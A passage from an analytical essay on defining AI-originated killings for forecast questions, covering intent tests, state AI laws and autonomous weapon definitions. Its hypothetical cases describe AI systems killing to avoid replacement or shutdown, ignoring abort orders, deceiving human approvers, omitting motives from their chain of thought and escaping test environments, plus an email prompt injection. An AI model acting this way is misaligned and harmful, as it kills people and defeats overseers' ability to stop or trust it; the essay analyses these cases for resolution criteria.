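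2. For some π̂, E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU(Y_π | W)].
3. No proper subset of Y or of any w(V) would satisfy condition 2.

Here E is the expected value, and ΣU is the sum of the agent's utility variables. The left side is the utility the agent expects from following π. The right side is the utility it expects from following π̂ when each variable V in Y is given the value it would have had under π in the settings w(V). W is the collection of all the sets w(V).

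This changes the result for the office agent in one respect. If the death stays fixed only in the setting where the alert would have saved the executive, leaving the alert alone is already worth 9, so condition 3 excludes the other settings. The agent intentionally causes the death if the alert would have saved him, but if he would have died anyway, it tried to kill him and had no effect. A question should therefore require both that the system intended the death and that its action caused it.

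Both definitions depend on what the agent believed. If the office agent cancels the alert because it thinks the alert is a drill, it doesn't intend the death, no matter how much it gains from the death.

Ashton starts from legal sources instead. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, can foresee by its own estimate that its action may cause the result, and aims at the result. The last condition is too loose for a forecast question. An agent meets it if it desires the result, or if it had an alternative that it could see was less likely to cause the result. The van had such an alternative because it could have driven more slowly. Ashton includes the second possibility because courts infer aims this way, for instance when someone points a loaded gun at a person's head and fires. But a question with this definition would count nearly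 every fatal crash that a car's software could have made less likely. A question writer should require that the agent desired the result, and add Ashton's rule that an agent also intends any result it causes as a necessary step toward something else it intends.

### Whether machines can intend anything

Many people will reject any test of intent because they think machines have no intentions. Tuovinen's survey of incidents assumes that today's systems have none. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) says it is unclear whether courts would ever accept that an AI system has intent, and describes ways to attribute intent to a system through its designers. One way is to treat any outcome the developer could have foreseen as intended, which would count many accidental deaths as intended. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) says some systems that learn by trial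 and error may display automatism, the legal term for behaviour a person is unaware of. If so, they may be unable to act intentionally.

The best reply is that the test requires only that the system would have acted differently if the death had not depended on what it did, which can be true of a system without a mind. Ward and colleagues give a version of their definition that refers only to behaviour. Let Γ be the system, treated as a function from situations to policies, and let M be the actual situation. Γ behaviourally intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to a minimal set Y for which Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_Y), where M_Y is the same situation with the outcomes in Y fixed in the relevant settings. They prove that this agrees with their main definition if the system maximizes its expected utility in every variation of the situation and departs from an alternative policy only for a strict gain.

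No real system fits that description exactly, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how closely language models fit it. The behavioural definition is also so broad that a thermostat counts as "intending" to warm a room, because it stops heating when the room is already warm. This matters little for a question about killing, because the second test excludes simple devices that people built or set to kill.

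Courts cannot directly observe human intentions either. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" and that they had to judge his intent by what he did and said. Ashton also points to animals that seem to act with intent without a human brain, such as crows that bend wire into hooks to get food. Readers who still dislike the word "intent" can instead write "acted in order to bring about the death" in the question, which is all the test requires.

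### Whether the agent needed him dead or only absent

A lawyer for the office agent might say that it did not want the executive to die, that it only needed him out of the way, and that a long coma would have worked just as well. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness: some harms are so close to a person's means that it is hard to say whether they are part of the means or a side effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution has emerged.

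The formal definitions have the same problem, because the answer depends on which variables the model contains. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, the person who pulls the lever intended to hit the man but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the person also intended the death. They think the second model is appropriate when the person can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

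The executive's case works the same way. If his death prevents the replacement, the death is a means. But if the model has his unconsciousness causing both his death and the failure to replace the agent, the death is a side effect, since the agent would need him unconscious even if the death were fixed. An experiment may not distinguish the two models, because an agent that learns the executive is certain to die also learns that he won't replace it, so it stops cancelling under either model.

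I think a question writer has to settle this by stipulation. The philosopher Warren Quinn suggests looking at whether an agent deliberately involves the victim in something to further its purpose, whether or not the harm itself is useful. Taken alone, this could include a surgical robot whose patient dies on the table, so the question also needs a condition about what the system knew:

A death also counts as intended if the system acted to put or keep the person in a condition such as being unconscious or trapped, as a means to its goal, and knew that this would almost certainly kill the person.

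The last clause has to require that death be almost certain given the condition, not given the action. Cancelling the alert kills the executive with a probability of only 0.9, which a lawyer could argue is not "almost certainly", but he is almost certain to die if he stays unconscious without help. Ashton treats an unreliable bomb the same way. The bomber obliquely intends the passengers' deaths even if the bomb will probably fail, because they are almost certain to die if it works.

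### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before they act. A resolver can't rely on this text alone, because it often leaves out what drove the answer. A common experiment is to slip a hint into a question and see whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, which found that reasoning models mentioned the hint in less than 20% of such cases.

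Those hints are artificial, but the problem also occurs without them. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews studies that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models, yet researchers still find frequent unfaithfulness in natural settings. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a user asks for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson is a fascist dictator. The model writes about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and nothing in its reasoning shows that it is overriding the request.

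A model's written reasoning may be especially unreliable evidence in cases of killing. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that models learn to produce reasons that human evaluators find acceptable, whether or not those reasons match what happened inside the models. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites a controlled study in which models seemed to follow alignment goals while leaving undesired topics out of their reasoning. A model that has learned not to write about harming people might cancel the alert and write only that it was clearing a backlog.

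*State over Tokens* cites work in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still give correct answers. A chain of thought that doesn't mention killing is therefore weak evidence that the death was a side effect. A written plan to kill is much better evidence of intent, especially if the system then carries it out step by step, but it isn't conclusive. A question that relied only on stated reasons would probably miss most of the killings it was meant to count.

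### Evidence a question can ask for

The criteria should name observable evidence, since nobody can observe a reason directly. The most informative evidence is a rerun with one fact changed. Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, getting the user to seek help was a reason for the first answer.

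Investigators could restore the office agent's situation from before the alert and rerun it with different facts. In one version, the executive is certain to die whatever the agent does. In another, he has no plans to replace it. If the agent cancels the alert in the original but in neither of these, his death was very likely its means of avoiding replacement. If it cancels in all three, it may just be clearing alerts. But it could also have two reasons, as in the example with the queue, so investigators should also fix both outcomes at once.

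Changing a fact in a test scenario can affect the system's behavior in unintended ways. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. The added sentence may have made it notice what it was translating, or given more weight to its training against harm. That is at least as likely as the mechanical reading, that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. A sentence about the executive's certain death could have the same effect on the office agent. One useful control would be a rerun that mentions a death in an earlier emergency without making the executive's death certain.

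Language models also vary between runs, so a single changed response proves little. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a procedure for judging after the event whether an autonomous system acted intentionally. The procedure generates a fixed number of scenarios close to the real one, scores the system's agency and intention across them, and adds more scenarios until the scores pass a threshold or the number of scenarios reaches a limit. A question writer could similarly fix the number of reruns and the required difference in advance, and would separately choose how much proof to require overall.

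Plans in logs are easier to get. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" and added that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it first had to get the user to say "monkey", steered the user into saying it, and then moved on to "banana". The plan, together with moving on once the user had said "monkey", is better evidence of intent than the plan alone. For a killing, the logs might show that the agent looked up how long the executive could survive without help and stopped interfering once that time had passed.

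Persistence after obstacles is also evidence of intent, since a malfunction rarely produces the same result by a second route. When the user said "apple" instead, GPT-4 kept steering toward "banana". If a colleague resends the alert and the office agent only cancels it again, the agent may still think the alert is a false alarm. But if it then sends the ambulance to the wrong address and locks the door to the executive's room, it is hard to think of an aim that all three actions serve except keeping help away from him.

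## Testing whether the aim to kill came from the AI or from a human

The first test can't tell a military drone from the office agent, because both can intend a death. The second test can, because a commander assigned the drone its lethal task, while nobody asked for or authorised the death that the office agent caused. The office agent's case is therefore an AI-originated killing.

### Four combinations

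An AI system can intend to kill someone whether or not a human asked it to, and a human can also kill using a system that has no such intent.

| | A human asked for the death | No human asked for the death |
|---|---|---|
| The system intended the death | Assigned killing: an army sends a drone to kill enemy soldiers, and it kills one. | AI-originated killing: the office agent cancels the emergency alert so that the executive dies before he can replace it. |
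| The system did not intend the death | Unwitting instrument: a nurse who wants a patient dead enters a false weight, and the pharmacy system prepares a fatal dose. | Side effect or malfunction: a delivery van speeds and hits a pedestrian. |

The nurse asks for a dose without mentioning death, but her task is still lethal because she intends the patient to die. The pharmacy system is like a courier who delivers a bomb thinking it is a clock. If the system worked out her plan and prepared the dose anyway, it would no longer be unwitting, but the case would stay in the same cell of the table as long as the death was not part of the system's reason for acting.

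A murderer can easily use AI agents that have no information about the planned death. For example, he can have one agent order a chemical and another book a courier. Such cases should count in a question about murders that people commit with AI, but not in one about AI that kills on its own decision. The first test already excludes them from the latter.

### The decisions inside a killing

People who order a killing rarely decide everything about it. Somebody or something has to decide whether anyone dies, who dies, when and how.

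| Killing | Whether anyone dies | Who | When | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A navy fires a missile that picks one ship out of a group | Human | System | Human | Human |
| An army sends a drone to spend a day hunting enemy soldiers | Human | System | System | Human |
| A man tells an agent to kill his business partner and leaves the rest to it | Human | Human | System | System |
| A border gun has permission to shoot intruders that it judges dangerous, and it shoots one | System | System | System | Human |
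| The office agent cancels the alert | System | System | System | System |

A question has to specify which of these decisions the system must make. "Will an AI system choose whom to kill?" includes the missile, which makes only that choice, but excludes the agent that plans the whole murder of a victim someone else named. "Will an AI system decide whether someone dies?" includes only the border gun and the office agent.

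The second test covers authorisation as well as requests because of the border gun. Nobody asked the gun to kill this intruder, and the officials who installed it may have hoped it would never fire, but they gave it permission to, so the death is not AI-originated. A forecast of how often governments let machines make life-and-death decisions should still count this death.

Many question writers use the word "autonomously" without defining it. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* resolves yes if developers try to disable or destroy one of their AI systems that cost at least $5 million, after it shows at least one of seven kinds of "power-seeking" behaviour. These include interfering with weapons, hacking, and opening a bank account or crypto wallet. Each one begins with "Autonomously", but the criteria never define the word.

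Suppose a user asks an agent to open a crypto wallet, and the agent does it without further help. The agent has shown power-seeking behaviour if "autonomously" means without supervision, but not if it means without a request. The headline also requires a shutdown "due to" the behaviour, while the criteria require only that the shutdown come afterwards. So if "autonomously" means without supervision, the question could resolve yes when a company retires an old model that once opened a wallet for a customer. The market has stood at 66%, but we can't tell from that which reading the traders had in mind.

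The question comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study in which AI experts rated it among the most informative about catastrophic risk, so even people experienced in forecasting can make this mistake. An item in *AI safety forecasting questions* about a model that sends "unauthorized copies of itself" across the internet is slightly better. It doesn't define "unauthorized" either, but the word at least refers to whether a human gave permission, not whether one was watching.

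### The removal test

A resolver can look for the source of an aim by imagining the same events without the human's request.

If the system would still have acted to kill had no human asked for or authorised this death, with the rest of the history unchanged, the aim came from the system. Otherwise, it came from the human.

The test must remove only requests to kill and keep all other instructions, because every AI system acts on some human instruction. The office agent kills only because a company gave it work and then planned to replace it, so a test that also removed the work would attribute every killing to a human. Nobody asked the office agent to kill, so the test removes nothing and the agent still cancels the alert. The drone loses its order to kill but keeps its flight plan, so it presumably flies over the valley and returns without killing anyone.

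The words "this death" are just as necessary. Suppose a drone has orders to kill enemy soldiers, and it kills its own commander because he is about to recall it. The orders didn't cover the commander, so they stay in the history. The drone still kills him, so the aim came from the drone. If the test removed the orders, the drone would have no reason to prevent a recall, the commander would survive, and the test would wrongly attribute the aim to the army.

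If the drone shoots a farmer because it mistakes him for a soldier, the farmer doesn't fit the description in the order, but the drone was trying to carry the order out. A request should therefore cover a death if the victim fits the request's description or if the system believed he did.

Investigators can sometimes run this test with the reruns that help establish intent. Suppose a colleague who hates the executive wrote to the office agent, "Make sure he doesn't get up again." If the agent cancels the alert in 48 of 50 reruns with the message and in 1 of 50 without it, the aim came from the colleague. If it still cancels the alert in 45 of the 50 reruns without the message, it would very probably have killed him anyway.

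In the second result, a human asked for the death, so it does not meet the definition of an AI-originated killing as one that no human asked for. But a question on misaligned AI loses good evidence if it excludes such a death. The writer can add a clause that counts it if the system would more likely than not have killed without the request. Without evidence that the system would have done so, a lethal request in the records should be enough to exclude the death. Otherwise, nearly every resolution will need an experiment.

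The removal test is about whether some person wanted or allowed a particular death and passed that on to the AI system, not about the ultimate origin of the system's aims. In one sense, all of those aims come from humans, since humans built and trained the system. But people's aims also have causes outside them, and we don't usually say that a murderer's parents wanted the victim dead.

### What state laws test instead

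Three US states already have statutes covering AI conduct that would be murder if a human did it. Question writers will be tempted to copy the wording because lawyers have reviewed it and it looks official.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

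- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engaging in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack or that, if a human had committed it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law also defines a "critical safety incident", which developers have to report. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". A loss of control qualifies even if it kills or injures only one person.

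New York's RAISE Act originally used different definitions from California's SB 53. The amending text in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces them with California's almost word for word, including the threshold of more than 50 people. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the amended Act and SB 53 define catastrophic risk identically. Illinois adopted its own definition in 2026, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to the other two. The Illinois law and the amended RAISE Act both take effect on January 1, 2027.

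The phrase about oversight describes how closely humans supervise the system, not where the aim came from. Davis Wright Tremaine shortens the clause to an "unsupervised" cyberattack or murder. Suppose a gang leader tells an agent to kill 60 witnesses and goes on holiday, and the agent kills them. Nobody supervised the agent, and a human who did the killing would be a murderer, so the clause applies even though the aim was entirely the gang leader's. Now suppose a supervisor reads the office agent's log as it works and can reverse any step. He sees "alert closed", assumes it is routine and does nothing. The company will argue that this oversight was meaningful, but the aim to kill was the agent's own.

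None of the three laws appears to define "meaningful". A person who approves 400 actions an hour may be meaningfully overseeing the system or may be approving them without review. A court could reasonably settle this after hearing evidence, but forecasters would have to guess how the resolver will settle it.

The comparison with murder is more useful. It excludes most accidents, and it also excludes ordinary warfare, because soldiers who lawfully kill enemy soldiers aren't murderers. SB 53 separately excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". But whether a killing is murder depends on the killer's state of mind, and the clause doesn't specify which state of mind to attribute to the imaginary human. Under the Model Penal Code, murder also includes some extremely reckless killings in which the killer didn't intend death, so the agent that suffocated people in a vault to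 save power could well count.

"Loss of control" has the advantage of requiring only one death, but SB 53 doesn't define the term or apply either test to it. An agent that ignores a stop command and keeps giving a patient the wrong drug might qualify, even if the cause is only a software fault.

The closest wording to the removal test is in the version of the RAISE Act that New York has since replaced. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a "safety incident" to include a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Asking whether a user requested the behaviour is too broad for a question about killing, since no user requests a malfunction either, and too narrow because the request might come from someone who isn't a user. Still, it is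 a better starting point than the wording that replaced it.

The next table applies each wording to three deaths and ignores the casualty thresholds.

| Wording | Agent that kills for a gang leader who isn't watching | Office agent that kills while a supervisor watches | Fatal software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act: unsupervised conduct that would be murder | Yes | Probably not | No |
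| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act: loss of control causing death | Probably not | Probably | Possibly |
| Original RAISE Act: behaviour other than at a user's request | No | Yes | Possibly |
| First test and removal test together | No | Yes | No |

Besides the supervision problem, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has two features that would make it unsuitable for a forecast question. A single incident that injures 51 people and kills nobody can meet the definition. The risk must also be foreseeable, so a killing that surprised everyone might not count. The Manifold market on a million deaths has the opposite problem, since it excludes deaths that the operators could have predicted.

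A writer who still wants to borrow from these laws should copy the exact words into the question and date them, because the laws may change. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September 2026 that Newsom had asked state agencies how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the resulting recommendations, which include broader reporting but are not yet law. The wording should come from the law itself because news summaries can be inaccurate. The September article gives SB 53's threshold as "50 or more deaths", but the law's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

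### Rules for contested instructions

The examples so far make it fairly clear whether a human asked for the death. Real instructions will often be vaguer or reach the system indirectly. The question writer can settle most of these cases in advance with a sentence or two each.

The most common worry about misaligned AI is that a system will kill in pursuit of a harmless goal. Suppose an agent's job is to keep a chemical plant running. An inspector is about to close the plant, so the agent locks her in a room that is filling with gas. Her death keeps the plant open, as the company wanted, but the company didn't ask the agent to kill her.

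> A goal is not a request for a death just because killing someone would achieve it.

The company may have been careless, and a court may hold it liable. Neither fact bears on who had the aim to kill.

Vague instructions are harder to judge. Henry II of England supposedly asked whether anyone would rid him of Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury. Four of his knights then killed Becket, and people still argue about whether the king meant them to. If a man tells an AI agent to "make sure she never testifies", a resolver faces the same problem, and the man has good reason to lie about what he meant. The rule should therefore depend on what the instruction conveyed.

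> A human asked for the death if most people, given the information the system had, would have understood the instruction as a wish for someone to die or as permission to kill.

By this rule, "whatever it takes" is a figure of speech if a sales manager writes it, but probably permission to kill if a gang leader does. A person's secret hope that the system will kill doesn't count if it never reached the system, because the system would have done the same thing without it.

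A killing can be AI-originated even when the human's instruction was malicious. If a man tells an agent to ruin his rival's business and the agent kills the rival, the killing is AI-originated because the agent chose the death. But it seems better to treat any request for serious violence as a request for death, so an agent that is told to break someone's legs and kills him instead would not count. This exception departs from the strict logic, but few readers would think an AI that exceeded an order to maim someone had come up with the violence itself.

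A prompt can also tell a system to play a killer. For example, someone might connect a language model to a building's controls, tell it to play the murderous computer in a horror story, and forget that the controls are real. The model locks the doors and shuts off the air, and someone inside dies. It would not have done this without the role, so under the removal test, the aim to kill came from the human, even though the human wanted only a story. Excluding the death also makes practical sense, because otherwise anyone could make the question resolve yes by writing a prompt that assigns such a role.

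> A death does not count if a human gave the system a role that included killing and the system killed while playing it, even if the human meant the killing to be pretend.

When a human assigns the system a role, the aim to kill is treated as the human's only if the role includes killing. If the system is assigned the role of a ruthless negotiator and it poisons the other side, the death counts as the AI's own decision.

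Safety tests need different treatment from role-play. SB 53 counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident, except in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A question about killing should have a narrower exception, which covers only tests in which the researchers told the system to kill or gave it a killer's role. Researchers might instead design a test in which an agent learns that it will be replaced and has the chance to let someone die, without telling it to do so. If the test went wrong and a real person died, the aim would still be the agent's. Such an accident is less far-fetched than it used to be. CalMatters' September article describes several incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked real websites and companies.

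Developers can train an aim into a system without writing a prompt. A militia might retrain a model on thousands of examples until it attacked members of one ethnic group on sight, then switch it on with no instructions. Removing all of the training would leave no system to test, so the test should remove only the part that was meant to make it kill.

Training counts as a request if people deliberately trained the system to kill and the death is of the kind they intended.

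The last condition matters if a company trains a guard robot to shoot armed attackers and it shoots the technician who comes to switch it off. That death counts as the robot's own decision. So does a killing by a model that developed a tendency to kill while its developers were training it for something else. A killing by a language model still counts even if, as some people will argue, the model was only imitating the murderous computers in novels it learned from, because the novelists didn't ask for anyone to be killed.

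Rerunning the case without the lethal part of the training would require training a second model, which could cost millions of dollars. The developer's training data and internal messages are more practical sources of evidence.

In a system with several AI agents, one agent often gives orders to another. If a planning agent decides that a witness must die and tells a drone to kill him, the drone is following an instruction that did not come from a human.

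> An instruction from an AI system does not count as a human request, so the resolver should trace the instructions back to either a human who asked for the death or a system that decided on it without being asked.

AI systems can also garble an instruction as they pass it along. Suppose a human writes "take out the guard", meaning that someone should lure him away from the door. A planning agent passes this on to a drone as "eliminate the guard", and the drone shoots him. No human asked for a death, but both systems were trying to do what the human wanted. A question about misaligned AI should probably exclude honest misreadings like this one as malfunctions. To keep the exclusion narrow, the question writer can require that the misreading caused the killing and that a person could have misread the message the same way.

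An outsider can tamper with a system's inputs by hiding an instruction to kill in an email that the agent will read. In this case the aim to kill came from a human, even though the attacker had no authority to give the agent orders. The original RAISE wording would misclassify this case because the attacker isn't a user.

> A request counts whoever made it, including someone with no right to instruct the system.

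An attacker can instead feed a car false images of an empty road, which makes the car his unwitting tool. Or he can send the office agent a forged memo about its replacement in the hope that it will kill the executive. The memo doesn't request a death, and an agent with no tendency to kill would read it and keep working. Iago does much the same to Othello, and we still hold Othello responsible for killing Desdemona. The simplest rule is that provocation isn't a request, so a death provoked by the memo counts as AI-originated. A question writer who worries that somebody will stage a provocation to win a bet can exclude deaths in which a person deceived the system to get someone killed.

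An attacker who steals a model and retrains it to kill falls under the rule about training. SB 53's critical safety incidents also include unauthorized access to, modification of, or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or bodily injury.

In the last kind of case, the system gets a human to do the killing. An agent might hire a man over the internet to cut a car's brake lines, or persuade a lonely user that his neighbour has to die. SB 53's wording is unclear here, because the killer's own part could count as "human intervention". The original RAISE Act covered conduct that amounted to soliciting or aiding a crime. But if a human did the harm, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the human's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably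 have prevented or mitigated the harm. These conditions concern the developer's responsibility, which a forecast question can ignore.

> A human who carries out a killing for the system has not thereby asked for it.

When a user and a chatbot encourage each other towards a killing, it matters which of them suggested it first. If a man suggested killing his neighbour and the chatbot then encouraged him, the idea was his. If the chatbot suggested it, investigators still have to show that it aimed to have the neighbour killed, because it may have been going along with what the man seemed to want. Such a chatbot would probably have talked him out of it just as readily if he had seemed to want that.

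## Applying the tests to military systems

A military mission file usually records whom a commander sent a drone to attack, where, and until when, so it is often easier to find out whether a human asked for a death in a war than for one in an office. But a forecaster can't tell from the standard terms why a system acted or who wanted the death. "Autonomous weapon" refers to who selects the target, and "human in the loop" refers to who can stop the attack.

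### Four definitions of an autonomous weapon

Question writers are most likely to copy the definition in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, has "human operator" instead of "operator". Dropping "human" did not change the definition's meaning, because the directive defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by AWS*.

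The directive also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that picks one ship out of a formation is semi-autonomous if the operator selected the formation. The directive does not cover mines.

This wording may change. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Defining Autonomy* that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision. CSIS wants the new definition to include the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. If the Pentagon agreed, a question that relied on "the current US definition" could start counting deaths that it excluded on the day it opened. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous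 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means, which is another reason to quote a dated text in the question.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons more broadly, as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors later trigger the strike. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. The same is true of landmines, which the ICRC regards as a crude form of autonomous weapon.

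China's definition is much narrower. In a 2018 working paper for the United Nations talks, it listed five features: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in the task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions or targets, and it learns in ways that go beyond human expectations. Few armies would want to buy such a weapon. A drone with a working off switch doesn't qualify, even if it selects and kills people by itself.

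The fourth definition comes from the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has drafted several versions. The Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes the November 2024 version, which required a system to "identify and/or select" a target and then engage it. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) required a system to "identify, select, and engage" the target. A weapon whose operator identifies the tanks and lets the software choose among them meets the 2024 version but arguably not the 2025 one.

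The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 contains the definition. Earlier that day, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, read out how the group understood this paragraph. Two points in an automatic United Nations transcript of his remarks matter here.

Paragraph 25 defines an autonomous weapon by what a system "is capable of", not by its purpose or primary function. A drone with an autonomous mode is an autonomous weapon even while a pilot flies it by hand. A question that counts deaths "caused by an autonomous weapon" under this definition could therefore resolve yes because of an ordinary piloted strike. The question writer has to add the condition that the system itself selected the target and began the attack in the case at hand.

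In den Bosch also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group. If the personnel pick out a particular formation, they have chosen the group themselves, so the weapon seems to fall outside the definition. If they specify only a category, such as enemy armour, and the system chooses which objects to attack, the weapon still meets the definition.

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with this text. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and any one of them could have blocked it because the CCW works by consensus, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without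 Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press). The definition could still change before 2028.

| Definition | Landmine | Missile that picks one ship from a formation its operator selected | Drone that hunts soldiers for a day and can be recalled | Software that lists people for an officer to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | No | No | Yes | No |
| ICRC | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| China, 2018 | No | No | No | No |
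| CCW, September 2026 | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | No |

Only China's definition seems to require AI, because it includes a condition about learning. A question about AI that uses one of the other three definitions has to add that requirement. None of the four covers the office agent that cancels an emergency call, because nobody built it as a weapon.

### In, on and out of the loop

A human is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. A human is *on the loop* if the weapon attacks by itself unless a person who is watching stops it. A human is *out of the loop* if nobody steps in after activation.

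The US military is considering a move from the first arrangement toward the others. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". The official was describing current systems, so the reply doesn't contradict what the doctrine says about future ones.

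Official standards for human involvement are usually vaguer than the loop terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes "meaningful human control" from British defence doctrine and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO's principles. These phrases are no easier for a resolver to apply than the "meaningful" oversight in the state laws.

The loop terms are precise enough to use in a question, but they don't show whether a system passes the second test. If an army sends a drone to kill enemy soldiers and nobody can call it back, the human is out of the loop, but the aim to kill is still the army's.

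A human can also approve a strike that kills someone no human wanted dead. Suppose a targeting program learns that an engineer on its own side is about to switch it off. It labels her house as an enemy command post, and an officer approves the strike. He would have refused if he had known who was in the house. A question about misaligned AI should count her death, so it needs a rule beyond whether a human was in the loop.

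> Approval that the system obtained by deceiving the person who gave it does not count as authorisation.

If the program had labeled the house a command post by mistake, the approval would still be valid and the death would be a case of misidentification.

### Orders and disobedience

Most autonomous weapons carry out an assigned lethal task, even when they choose which individual to kill. The CCW text explicitly states that a weapon can be autonomous even if "a human operator sets the parameters of the target(s)". An army that lets a weapon choose the victim has usually already made the separate decision to kill people.

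The GGE on LAWS listed limits that states should put on autonomous weapons, including the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It also wanted humans to be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and to prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters. These limits give a resolver a written record of what a human authorised. An attack outside them may be AI-originated, though most such attacks will probably be mistakes.

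Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy armoured vehicles north of a river until 18:00.

| What the drone does | Why | How to count the death |
|---|---|---|
| Kills a farmer on a tractor north of the river | It takes the tractor for an armoured vehicle | Misidentification |
| Crosses the river and destroys an armoured vehicle | Jamming has shifted its position reading by two kilometres | Fault |
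| Attacks after the commander has sent an abort order | The order never arrived | Assigned task |
| Crosses the river and kills a technician | He is about to ground it, which would end its mission | AI-originated |
| Registers the abort order, switches off its receiver and attacks | It puts finishing the mission above obeying | AI-originated |

Investigators can tell many of these cases apart by rerunning them in a simulator with the drone's information corrected. If the drone stays north of the river once it has the right coordinates, the original crossing was a fault. If it still crosses, but only when the technician is there to ground it, it had a reason of its own for killing him.

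The removal test, in which we imagine the same events without the human's request, does not account for the abort order. Without the original order, the drone would not have attacked anything, so under the test the aim counts as the commander's, even though he tried to stop the attack. But a weapon that keeps killing after its owners have told it to stop is among the main things people fear from misaligned AI, so the question should state explicitly that such cases count.

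An order to kill stops counting as a request once a human withdraws it and the system registers the withdrawal in time to stop.

The last condition excludes a missile that gets the order half a second before impact.

Orders can also permit a system to defend itself. During the September talks, Turkey put on record its understanding that one paragraph of the report does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection, within parameters that a human has authorised. Suppose an army lets a ground robot shoot anyone who attacks it. If the robot shoots an enemy soldier who is planting a charge under it, the army authorised the death. If it identifies its own mechanic and shoots her to stop her from removing the battery, the killing is AI-originated. But if the order was to shoot anyone who touches the robot, the army authorised her death too.

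The first test is hard to apply to many weapons because they are built to recognise objects, not people. An anti-ship missile may have no information about a crew. It would attack an empty ship just as readily, so the sailors' deaths play no part in why it acts, even if the navy launched it to kill them. Under the strict version of the first test, the missile is then closer to an unwitting instrument than to an assigned killer. The distinction matters somewhat in diplomacy, since the ICRC (2026) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans directly. It doesn't affect a question about AI-originated killings, because a human asked for the deaths either way. A question about the spread of autonomous weapons should leave out the first test and count anyone who dies in an attack whose target the system selected.

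### What the recorded cases establish

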